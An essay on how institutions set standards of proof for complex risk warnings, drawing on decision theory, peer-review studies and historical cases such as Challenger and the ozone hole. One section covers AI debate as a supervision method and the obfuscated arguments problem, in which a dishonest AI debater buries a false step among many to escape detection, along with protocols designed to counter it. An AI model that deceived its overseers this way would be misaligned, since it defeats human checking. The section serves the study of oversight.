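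In 2000, Heather Douglas applied the argument to research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* recounts her point that too many false positives in animal studies would lead to overregulation of dioxins, and too many false negatives to underregulation. A toxicologist who chooses a level of statistical significance is partly choosing how to balance these two risks.

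The usual reply is that scientists can report probabilities and let someone else decide what to accept. That would improve many filters, since "5.6 percent" is more useful to a decision maker than "rejected". But a reviewer with 1,000 claims still has to choose which ones to estimate carefully, and that choice also produces misses and false alarms.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski objects to accepting any single hypothesis when the data fit several. He also criticizes the standard procedure in medical trials, which allows a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a better one. The theory of testing doesn't justify those numbers, and they don't reflect how much patients lose from each error.

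Manski prefers a rule called minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. For example, a funder might know that each $1 million does between 3 and 4 units of good when spent on a familiar risk, and between 1 and 9 when spent on an obscure one. If nobody can credibly narrow these ranges, putting everything into the familiar risk could forgo as much as 6 units per million, and putting everything into the obscure one could forgo 3. Putting two-thirds of the money into the obscure risk limits the largest possible regret to 2. A funder who only wanted the best guaranteed result would put everything into the familiar risk.

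With this approach, a funder can act without first deciding which risk is real. But the answer depends heavily on the ends of the ranges, so an advocate can attract money by claiming a spectacular best case. The funder still needs a standard for which possibilities are credible enough to include.

Manski also describes an incentive toward false certainty. Scientists reward strong new findings, and the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations, so researchers are tempted to make assumptions they can't defend. Favoring defensible arguments can discourage this, because a range that rests on weak assumptions is hard to attack. But a single number is easier to take in than a range, so favoring fluent arguments probably has the opposite effect.

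### Convincing arguments are cheap

So far the example favors a looser filter, but it assumes that nobody is trying to get false claims through. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, gives the best-known argument for resisting clever arguments. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading similar authors, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another, finally changed his mind. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should trust professors of archaeology.

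If false claims are as likely as true ones to come with a convincing argument, the Bayes factor is 1, and such an argument shouldn't change a reader's belief in the claim. The reader is then right to ignore even an argument they can't refute.

Alexander trusts his own reasoning except on subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He admits that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong.

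Ignoring an argument means going back to the prior, which may already be high enough to justify action. In the example, 7.7 percent of complex claims are true before anyone reads the arguments for them, well above the 2 percent threshold. So someone who can't evaluate complicated arguments about AI has no reason to treat the risk as zero.

But making arguments easier to produce can lower the prior. Suppose AI writing tools make complex claims so easy to produce that the organization receives 6,000 false ones instead of 600, along with the same 50 true ones. If the reviewers keep the same pass rates, they accept 120 false complex claims and 15 true ones, so only 11 percent of what they accept is true. Of the complex claims they reject, only 0.6 percent are true, which is below the threshold. The total loss would be 6,000*F* from acting on every complex claim, 2,500*F* from ignoring all of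 them, and 1,870*F* from keeping the strict filter. The strict filter is now the best of the three options, although it was much too strict for the original claims and a miss is still 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

An organization therefore needs to know where the claims it evaluates come from. A forum that anyone can flood with generated essays may need a stricter filter than a meeting of 20 researchers who have each spent a year on one problem.

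### Flaws that nobody can locate

Long arguments create another difficulty, which researchers have studied in work on AI debate. In this proposed supervision method, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the result. Each debater attacks one step of the other's argument, then one part of that step, and so on until the dispute is simple enough for the human to settle. The aim is to let a person check work that is too complicated to check as a whole.

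In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, at least one of which has a wrong answer. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the honest debater has time to check 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 2 percent. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the effort needed to refute such an argument can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while the effort needed to produce it grows far more slowly.

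This strongly supports skeptics of long arguments, because it means a critic's failure to find a flaw can be very weak evidence that there is none. It also limits how much defensibility is worth, since an argument may survive criticism only because nobody has the time to examine it properly.

One response is to let the critic express doubt about a group of claims without knowing which of them is false. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater, Alice, breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the critic, Bob, only gives each claim a probability. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that judgment.

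In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, Bob can either challenge one of Alice's supporting claims or win by showing that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that small errors in the supporting claims would overturn it.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the overall claim is false, at most half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, the chance that it is one she misdescribed is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1 in 4. Ten such picks would catch her about 94 percent of the time.

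Now suppose she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One false paper would overturn her majority, and Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with one pick. Under the new rules he doesn't have to look for it, because he can object that the argument is too fragile.

Li and colleagues prove that Bob's number of checks depends on this sensitivity and not directly on the number of supporting claims. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses only people's verdicts and nothing about how they reach them. So a reader who wants to be strict should ask how many errors could each overturn an argument on their own before asking how long it is. A conjunctive argument with ten steps does badly on this test, since any one false step breaks it. An argument from 99 studies, 66 of which agree, can do well despite being much longer.

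This is harder to apply outside the theory, because the debaters must agree in advance on how the supporting claims combine, such as by majority vote, and people who argue about AI strategy often disagree about that. A true claim can also lose if the only available argument for it is fragile. The rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* make a similar tradeoff. They protect against false conclusions in all cases but may fail to establish true ones whose supporting arguments are unstable.

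A high standard of proof is cautious when a developer has to prove that its system is safe, but not when a critic has to prove that the system is dangerous.

### How reviewers treat unusual work

Journals and funders have used strict filters for decades, but researchers can rarely measure what those filters miss, because nobody knows the true value of rejected work. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) used later citations as a proxy for that value. They followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. Editors and reviewers did fairly well overall, since papers with better reviews later received more citations. But the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

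The three journals missed all of the top 14 papers, but this is weak evidence that editors are prejudiced against outstanding papers. The journals published only 62 of the manuscripts. If they had chosen those 62 at random from the manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere, they would still have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time. The result does suggest that the editors weren't very good at spotting outstanding papers. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and an editor may turn down an excellent paper because it doesn't suit the journal's readers.

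A broader comparison is more favorable to gatekeepers. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, papers rejected by one journal received only about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Filters can therefore work well on average and still fail on the few most important cases. The average may be what matters for a journal, but for an organization looking for catastrophic risks, one miss could outweigh hundreds of correct rejections.

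Reviewers are also inconsistent. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, with invented authors at obscure institutions. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. The journals reviewed nine of the articles again and rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method. Prestige may explain some of the rejections, but journals that reject most submissions would also have rejected most of the nine if they had chosen at random. In clinical neuroscience, Rothwell and Martyn found that reviewers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

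The most careful evidence on grants comes from Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with a US medical school that was funding research on an endocrine disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers for review, and reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities. To measure a proposal's novelty, they counted how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier medical research.

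Going from no new pairs to all new pairs lowered the expected score by 2.67 points on a ten-point scale. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised scores.

The estimate depends on comparing proposals that are similar in topic, format and the author's record. Without those adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and could easily have been chance. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel projects are worse on average. If they are, the reviewers were partly right, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of the penalty was a mistake. A penalty for novelty also isn't necessarily a penalty for complexity, since a new worry can be simple, such as "Nobody has tested these agents together."

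A second finding is more secure because it rests on the random assignment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, probably because specialists notice more problems. The gap between the nearest and most distant reviewers was about one point. A risk claim reviewed by specialists may therefore look less defensible than an equally good one reviewed by generalists, so an organization should compare scores from different panels carefully.

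### Searching where there is already some light

Risks worth studying can go neglected even when every reviewer judges well. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when researchers can see the results of earlier work. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

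In their model, a group chooses among projects of unknown value over two periods. Everyone learns the results of the first period before choosing again. Suppose there are five researchers and five projects, and each project has a 60 percent chance of being worth 0, a 20 percent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 10. With no information, each researcher tries a different project and earns 3 on average in the first period. In the second period, they all move to the best project found. The chance that at least one project is worth 10 is 67 percent, and each researcher earns about 11 on average over the two periods.

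Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 5. A researcher who tries something else gives up an average of 2 in the first period for a 20 percent chance of gaining 5 in the second, which is worth only 1. So everyone picks the known project twice and earns a total of 10, and nobody finds a project worth 10. The information is accurate and each choice is sensible, but the group does worse because nobody counts the benefit of exploring to others.

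When Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a similar game with real participants, revealing a middling project reduced the group's earnings by 5 percent and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56 percent. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped.

The researchers then examined genetic research on 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than for those where early results had all been poor. The average delay was 2.8 years. Diseases aren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the researchers also used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study and tend to get attention first. This analysis supported the same conclusion. The effect was weaker where there was more competition.

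If alignment researchers behave similarly, a risk that already has a decent test could attract most of the effort even if everyone agrees that an untested risk might be more important. A better standard of proof wouldn't fix this. A funder would have to pay people to explore, since most of the benefits of exploring go to others.

### When reviewers want more complexity

Strict reviewers don't always favor simple work. Reviewer guidelines at the main language technology conferences list quick but bad reasons for dismissing a paper, including that its method is too simple. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *LazyReview* that such shortcuts made up 24.3 percent of the problems authors reported with reviews at one major conference in 2023. That figure covers every kind of shortcut, including complaints about language errors, which penalize papers for being hard to read. In their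 own sample, the most common shortcut was asking for extra experiments without a good reason.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers can catch this bias by asking whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, a paper that reports one simple idea that improves results and two that failed should score higher than a paper that combines all three without testing which of them helped. Favoring the combined version would reward its authors for leaving out that test.

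Reviewers may also reward complicated language, though this can change. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) analyzed 124,615 reviews from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In 2018, abstracts that used long general-purpose words more often scored higher, by 0.142 standard deviations per standard deviation of complexity. By 2025 the relationship had disappeared (−0.015).

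The papers might have changed, so Zheng compared the human scores with reviews that one family of AI models wrote in early 2025 for papers from every year. The AI reviewers rewarded elaborate vocabulary about equally throughout (0.080 and 0.082), which suggests that the human reviewers had changed. A plausible reason is that AI tools had made elaborate prose easy to produce, so it no longer indicated much effort or skill. If so, people can learn fairly quickly to discount a signal that has become easy to produce, which is encouraging for anyone worried about large numbers of clever arguments. However, the study measured only abstracts, and inflated vocabulary is easier to notice than a subtly bad argument.

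### Letting more true claims through

Lowering the standard of proof for every claim lets through too many false ones when many of the claims are false. Funders and scientists have tried more selective changes, three of which suit complicated risk claims.

In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly worst and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some of its grants since 2013. The choice of which proposals enter the lottery matters a great deal. In the original example, the reviewers accepted 97 claims, of which 55 were true. If the organization replaced 20 of these with complex claims drawn at random from the rejected ones, it would lose about 11 true claims and gain about 1.

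A lottery makes more sense where reviewers can't tell which claims are more likely to be true. Suppose they agree on the best 60 claims and have 37 places left for the next 120, a quarter of which are true. If their ranking of those 120 reflects only chance and a taste for simplicity, drawing lots will find as many true claims, about 9, and give complex claims the same chance as simple ones. If the ranking contains information about which claims are true, the lottery discards some of that information.

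Another option is to let a single reviewer fund a proposal that the others reject. Denmark's Villum Foundation has given reviewers such a "golden ticket" in one of its programs. To see how much difference this can make, imagine that five reviewers judge each of the 650 complex claims independently, and that each reviewer recognizes 30 percent of the true ones and mistakenly likes 2 percent of the false ones:

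| Rule | True claims accepted (of 50) | False claims accepted (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five reviewers in favor | 8 | 0 |
| At least one reviewer in favor | 42 | 58 |

With *M* = 50*F*, the second rule is far better, because 34 additional misses do much more harm than 58 false alarms. But this advantage depends on the reviewers having different backgrounds. If all five studied the same subject and like the same arguments, one reviewer will rarely approve a claim that the majority would reject. A real scheme also has to limit the number of tickets, so that reviewers save them for claims they strongly believe in and it is harder for many clever arguments to get through.

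Neither change helps people find out which side is right. Adversarial collaboration can, because opponents design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig did this in a dispute over the conjunction fallacy, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results in 2001. They still interpreted some findings differently, but the method makes it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result by criticizing the experiment.

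The method could work well for the developer that tests its agents only one at a time. Suppose the organization puts the probability that errors will spread dangerously among the agents at 5.6 percent, the average for rejected complex claims. A worried researcher and a skeptic agree to connect 200 agents, plant an error in one and see whether more than 20 others copy it. They also agree that more than 20 would copy it 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 15 percent of the time if it isn't. If more than 20 do, the probability of the danger rises to 24 percent. If not, it falls to 1.4 percent, below the 2 percent threshold, and the developer can reasonably spend its money on something else.

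## Checking the standard of proof against historical cases

We need historical cases to tell whether institutions have rejected true warnings because the warnings were complicated, since invented numbers can only illustrate how a filter might go wrong. The famous cases are weaker evidence of this than they seem. In some, people objected to a missing number or mechanism, not to complexity. In others, the truth was simpler than what most experts believed.

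### Airborne COVID-19 and the two-meter rule

In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. It assumed that the virus travels mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground within a meter or two, so it advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands. Other scientists thought that infected people also breathe out much smaller particles, which float, build up in closed rooms and can infect someone on the far side.

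That claim can be stated in one sentence, but it is complicated to act on because the risk depends on ventilation, room size, how long people stay, how loudly they talk and how well their masks fit. A rule like "stay two meters apart" is much easier to communicate to the public.

Evidence for airborne spread appeared early. That same month a singer with symptoms attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State, and 52 of the other 60 people there fell ill. Some of them had stood close together and shared snacks, so this outbreak alone couldn't settle the question. Defenders of the droplet theory also pointed out that people mostly catch the disease from someone nearby. But floating particles, like cigarette smoke, are densest near their source, so both theories predict that pattern.

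Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the resistance to the earlier rejection of a false theory. For most of history, people blamed many diseases on bad air, or miasma. In the nineteenth century, scientists found that cholera, malaria and childbed fever spread in other ways, and doctors came to see airborne infection in general as unlikely. Jimenez and colleagues write that before COVID-19, doctors widely accepted only a few diseases as airborne, those that clearly infected people who were not in the same room.

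The droplet theory never had to meet such a strict test. This uneven burden of proof probably did more harm than the complexity of the airborne theory, though the droplet rule's simplicity may have helped it last. Research during the pandemic showed that airborne transmission is a major route for COVID-19, and WHO changed its public guidance in 2021. Opening windows would have been worthwhile long before that, because it takes little effort and airborne spread only had to be plausible to justify it.

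### The ozone hole

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments took the warning seriously. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) cites an estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone, with a 95 percent confidence range of 5 to 28 percent. By 1984 the Academy had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. The Asahi Glass Foundation (2004) says that theories before the ozone hole's discovery suggested a loss of a few percent in a century.

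In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. The models had not predicted this because they included only reactions between gases. As the chemist Susan Solomon told MIT Technology Review, people "didn't think surface chemistry mattered" at that height.

According to Solomon's explanation, most of the chlorine is normally locked up in compounds that don't destroy ozone. During the dark Antarctic winter, the air gets cold enough for icy clouds to form, and reactions on their surfaces turn these compounds into a form that sunlight easily breaks apart. When the sun returns in spring, it frees the chlorine, which then destroys ozone quickly. This ozone loss therefore required pollution, extreme cold, clouds and returning sunlight in the right order. Someone who had proposed this sequence in 1980 and multiplied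 cautious probabilities for the four conditions might have dismissed it.

But nobody seems to have judged that argument against a standard of proof before the hole appeared. The modelers left out the cloud reactions, but they had not rejected a warning about them. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, separates harms that nobody foresaw from warnings that people ignored. The polar hole belongs mostly with the unforeseen harms, so a lower standard of proof would not have helped.

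The confidence range is more instructive. It concerned the long-term average over the whole earth, so a seasonal loss in one region doesn't strictly refute it. But the Academy derived the range from uncertainty about the numbers in its calculations, so the range could not account for reactions missing from the models. Ord and colleagues warn against this when they distinguish a calculated risk from the chance that the calculation is flawed.

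In 1987, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found a reactive form of chlorine where the ozone was disappearing, which largely settled the cause. Modeling the ozone loss took longer. NOAA's *Future Cl-Br Loading and Ozone Depletion*, part of a 1991 international assessment, describes only three models that included polar clouds, and even those simulations were incomplete.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in September 1987, while the aircraft campaign was still under way. The short argument that CFCs release chlorine and chlorine destroys ozone was enough to justify action, even though it led to badly wrong expectations for Antarctica. This counts somewhat against the idea that short arguments lead policy astray.

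### Castle Bravo and the lithium story

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*. Radioactive fallout reached several inhabited atolls.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked part of the fuel. About 40 percent of its lithium was lithium-6, which they knew would contribute to the explosion. They supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the miscalculation to the lithium fuel's unexpected contribution. People who write about catastrophic risk often cite the story because it seems to show a simple model failing by leaving something out. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop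 the Large Hadron Collider, credits the example to Ord and colleagues and asks whether the theoretical case for the collider's safety could be just as flawed.

However, the explanation is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that physicists had hardly studied the relevant lithium-7 reaction before the test. Their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, an important fusion fuel, grew by a factor of more than six between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 turned out to have contributed little to the yield. Scientists at Livermore, the other main US weapons laboratory, checked this with their own codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions,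 and say the real cause may never be known. (Their result covers only Bravo. *The Black Hole Case* gives the same explanation for a later test, Castle Romeo, which also far exceeded its predicted yield.)

The size of the explosion wasn't a complete surprise either. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, reports that the designers had calculated a maximum possible yield of 15 megatons and sent this figure to the test's scientific leaders 11 days beforehand. The rule was to use the maximum yield when planning how to protect people and the most probable yield when planning how to protect equipment. William Ogle, one of the scientific leaders, had based aircraft safety distances on his own, even higher limit, which may have saved lives.

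That rule is a good example of setting the standard of proof by how much harm a mistake would do, but it didn't protect the islanders from the fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached them even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size. They also reject another popular explanation, that the wind shifted unexpectedly, because the winds at the important heights differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, within the normal error.

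The Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of about two, so the case still supports the general warning that a model can omit something important. But it is not evidence of a bias against complexity, because nobody knows what the designers got wrong or whether anyone had warned them. Bravo also shows why case histories need checking. The lithium story gives one clear cause and fits the order of events, and people repeated it for decades, even in internal Los Alamos documents.

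### Warnings without numbers or a mechanism

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal. In the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F, a worrying amount of hot gas had leaked past a seal. The engineers expected temperatures near 30°F for this launch.

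NASA managers replied that gas had also leaked during a launch at 75°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, that he had been unable to quantify his concern. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

This warning was neither long nor complicated. It failed because the engineers couldn't defend it with numbers, although the numbers existed. The Rogers Commission showed that if one looks only at the flights with O-ring damage, the damage seems unrelated to temperature. The flights without damage change the picture:

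| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights were among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. A record of AI failures can mislead people in the same way if it leaves out comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) estimated from the earlier flights that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. The 31°F estimate is rough because it required extending the trend more than 20 degrees below the coldest data. But even a much lower risk would have justified waiting for a warmer day.

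In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers who approved the launch followed NASA's normal practice, which demanded quantitative evidence and treated intuition as weak. She disputes the common view that they broke the rules to keep to a schedule. If she is right, the fault lay in the standard of proof itself, which people had to meet to argue for a delay but not to argue for flying.

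The other famous case is continental drift, which the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912. He argued that the continents had once been joined, which would explain why their coastlines fit together, why the same fossils and rock formations appear on both sides of the Atlantic, and why places that are now hot have traces of ancient glaciers. His critics needed a separate land bridge for each set of matching fossils, so his hypothesis was simpler in that it needed fewer causes.

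Wegener's case was much weaker on mechanism. He suggested that tides and the earth's rotation moved the continents, but Harold Jeffreys, who also wanted to give simpler laws higher prior probabilities, showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on faulty surveys that had Greenland moving west by many meters a year, when the true rate is a few centimeters at most.

The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the missing mechanism was not the main obstacle to accepting continental drift. Geologists had accepted ice ages long before anyone could explain them. She thinks American geologists in particular objected to Wegener's method, because he seemed to start from a theory and then look for facts to support it. Critics may state their most respectable objection rather than their main one, which is a reason to be careful with stated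 objections.

In the 1960s, surveys of the seafloor found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, which meant that new crust was forming there and spreading outward. Most geologists changed their minds within a few years, although they still disagreed about what drives the motion. So they required evidence that was hard to explain in any other way, but not an agreed mechanism. That standard seems reasonable, even if it took half a century to meet.

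### When the simpler explanation was true

Medicine has at least two famous cases of experts rejecting a simple truth in favor of something more complicated. There should be few such cases if filters mainly rejected complicated truths.

In the early 1980s doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, which they linked to stress, diet and smoking. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, thought the main cause was a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. They found it in most of their ulcer patients. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

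Other doctors had reasons to doubt Warren and Marshall's claim that bacteria cause ulcers. Most experts believed that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid, and a 1954 study of more than 1,000 stomach samples had found none. Most infected people also never get an ulcer. Warren and Marshall were little known and worked in Perth, far from the leading centers of research, which probably made other doctors less likely to listen. Their idea replaced a list of causes with one germ that antibiotics could kill, so doctors had no reason to reject it as too complicated.

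Clinical trials settled the matter. In one, published by Hentschel and colleagues in 1993, ulcers returned within a year in 8 percent of patients given antibiotics and 86 percent of those given a placebo. The US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994. A decade is a long wait for someone with an ulcer, but it isn't obviously too long for discovering a bacterium, showing that it causes disease and testing a cure.

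In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis worked in a Vienna hospital with two maternity clinics. In 1846 about 11 percent of the mothers died in the clinic where doctors and medical students worked, compared with about 3 percent in the one that midwives ran. The doctors and students also dissected corpses, and Semmelweis concluded that they were carrying something from the bodies to the mothers. In 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 about 1.3 percent of mothers died in each clinic.

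Many leading doctors rejected his theory despite this seemingly overwhelming evidence. Semmelweis couldn't say exactly what the harmful matter was, he delayed publishing a full account until 1861, and he insulted his critics. The philosopher K. Codell Carter, who translated Semmelweis's book, emphasizes another reason. Most doctors thought that childbed fever had many causes, such as weather, diet and anxiety, so they found Semmelweis's claim that every case came from decaying organic matter far too simple.

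Semmelweis was wrong about some details. The cause was bacteria rather than decay itself, and doctors could also carry the bacteria from living patients. Louis Pasteur and others identified the bacteria decades later. But the hospital didn't need to settle the theory before acting, because even a doctor who thought Semmelweis had only a 10 percent chance of being right should still have washed his hands.

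### Simple alarms that failed

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that population was growing faster than the food supply and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s no matter what anyone did. The argument was short and vivid, and the book sold millions of copies.

Famines in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia for example, killed a few million people at most, and the world's death rate fell. The reasons were more complicated than the argument for alarm. Plant breeders had developed wheat and rice that yielded far more grain, and governments helped farmers buy fertilizer and irrigate their land. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Birth rates also began to fall in many countries.

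A filter that favored short arguments would have chosen Ehrlich's warning over a reassurance that depended on plant genetics, farm prices and family decisions. Ehrlich deserves credit for making a testable forecast, but it was wrong, and the fear of overpopulation that he and many others spread helped justify a campaign in which India sterilized millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure.

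An official alarm from the same decade also rested on an easily understood pattern. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a US Army base in January 1976 and killed one. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Some scientists believed that major epidemics came every 11 years, which would make the next one due in 1977. Others believed that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population.

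The epidemic never came. The government stopped the program after vaccinating 40 million people, because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

That doesn't make the decision unreasonable. The program's budget was $135 million, while the milder of the two previous pandemics had cost the country $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people. If vaccination could have prevented all the economic damage, a 3.5 percent chance of a similar pandemic would have been enough to justify the budget.

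But there may have been a better option. One adviser proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never discussed the idea properly. British researchers also gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A complicated plan with a trigger for each stage might have kept most of the protection while exposing far fewer people to the vaccine, but it was harder to argue for than "better to be safe than sorry."

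The saccharin scare followed a similar pattern. Studies found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States decided to require a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats doesn't apply to people. It was sensible at the time to infer that something that causes cancer in animals may also cause it in people, and the exception was too specific for anyone to have guessed.

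### Counting only the vindicated

Lists of great dismissed ideas leave out the dismissed ideas that were wrong, just as the O-ring chart left out undamaged flights. Wegener and Semmelweis are famous because they turned out to be largely right. Few books cover the many doctors whose theories of childbed fever were wrong.

Suppose experts in some field dismiss 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are true. Historians later write about 15 of the true ones and five of the false ones. In those histories, 75 percent of the dismissed warnings are true, although the figure for all dismissed warnings is 2 percent. If 300 of the 1,000 warnings had been true, the historians might still have written about 15 true ones and five false ones. A reader of the histories can't tell these cases apart, even though the experts' screening might be working well in the first and would be failing badly in the second.

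For *Challenger*, it would help to know how often engineers had raised similar objections before other launches, and how many of those flights went well anyway. If they objected before every launch, the managers had some reason to discount the objections. If this was their first formal recommendation not to launch, it should have carried great weight.

The histories also leave out misses that nobody has discovered. If a chemical slightly raises the rate of a common disease, historians may never write about the warning that was dismissed. Complicated harms are probably harder to trace back to a warning than a shuttle explosion is, so famous cases may underrepresent the kind of miss that matters here. The selection of cases therefore biases the evidence in both directions, and there is no simple way to correct for it.

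A historical case can show that a particular mistake is possible, and sometimes how it happened. Estimating how common the mistake is requires collecting warnings without regard to how they turned out.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's first collection of case histories contained only warnings that people should have heeded, which left an obvious gap. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they considered suitable. The agency also acknowledged that the contributors had strong views and that most had taken part in the events they described.

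Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap for the second collection, published in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm, ranging from acid rain to electric blankets. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies or national agencies, or against the research literature if there were no such reviews.

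To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk didn't exist. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
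| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed risks.

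If its classifications are right, the review shows that many people call warnings false alarms too readily, since at least 28 of the 88 alleged false alarms involved real risks. But it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Four of the 88 cases, or 5 percent, were clear false alarms, but the share would be 41 percent if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each. Among the 32 cases with a clear verdict, 28 real and 4 false, the share is 12.5 percent.

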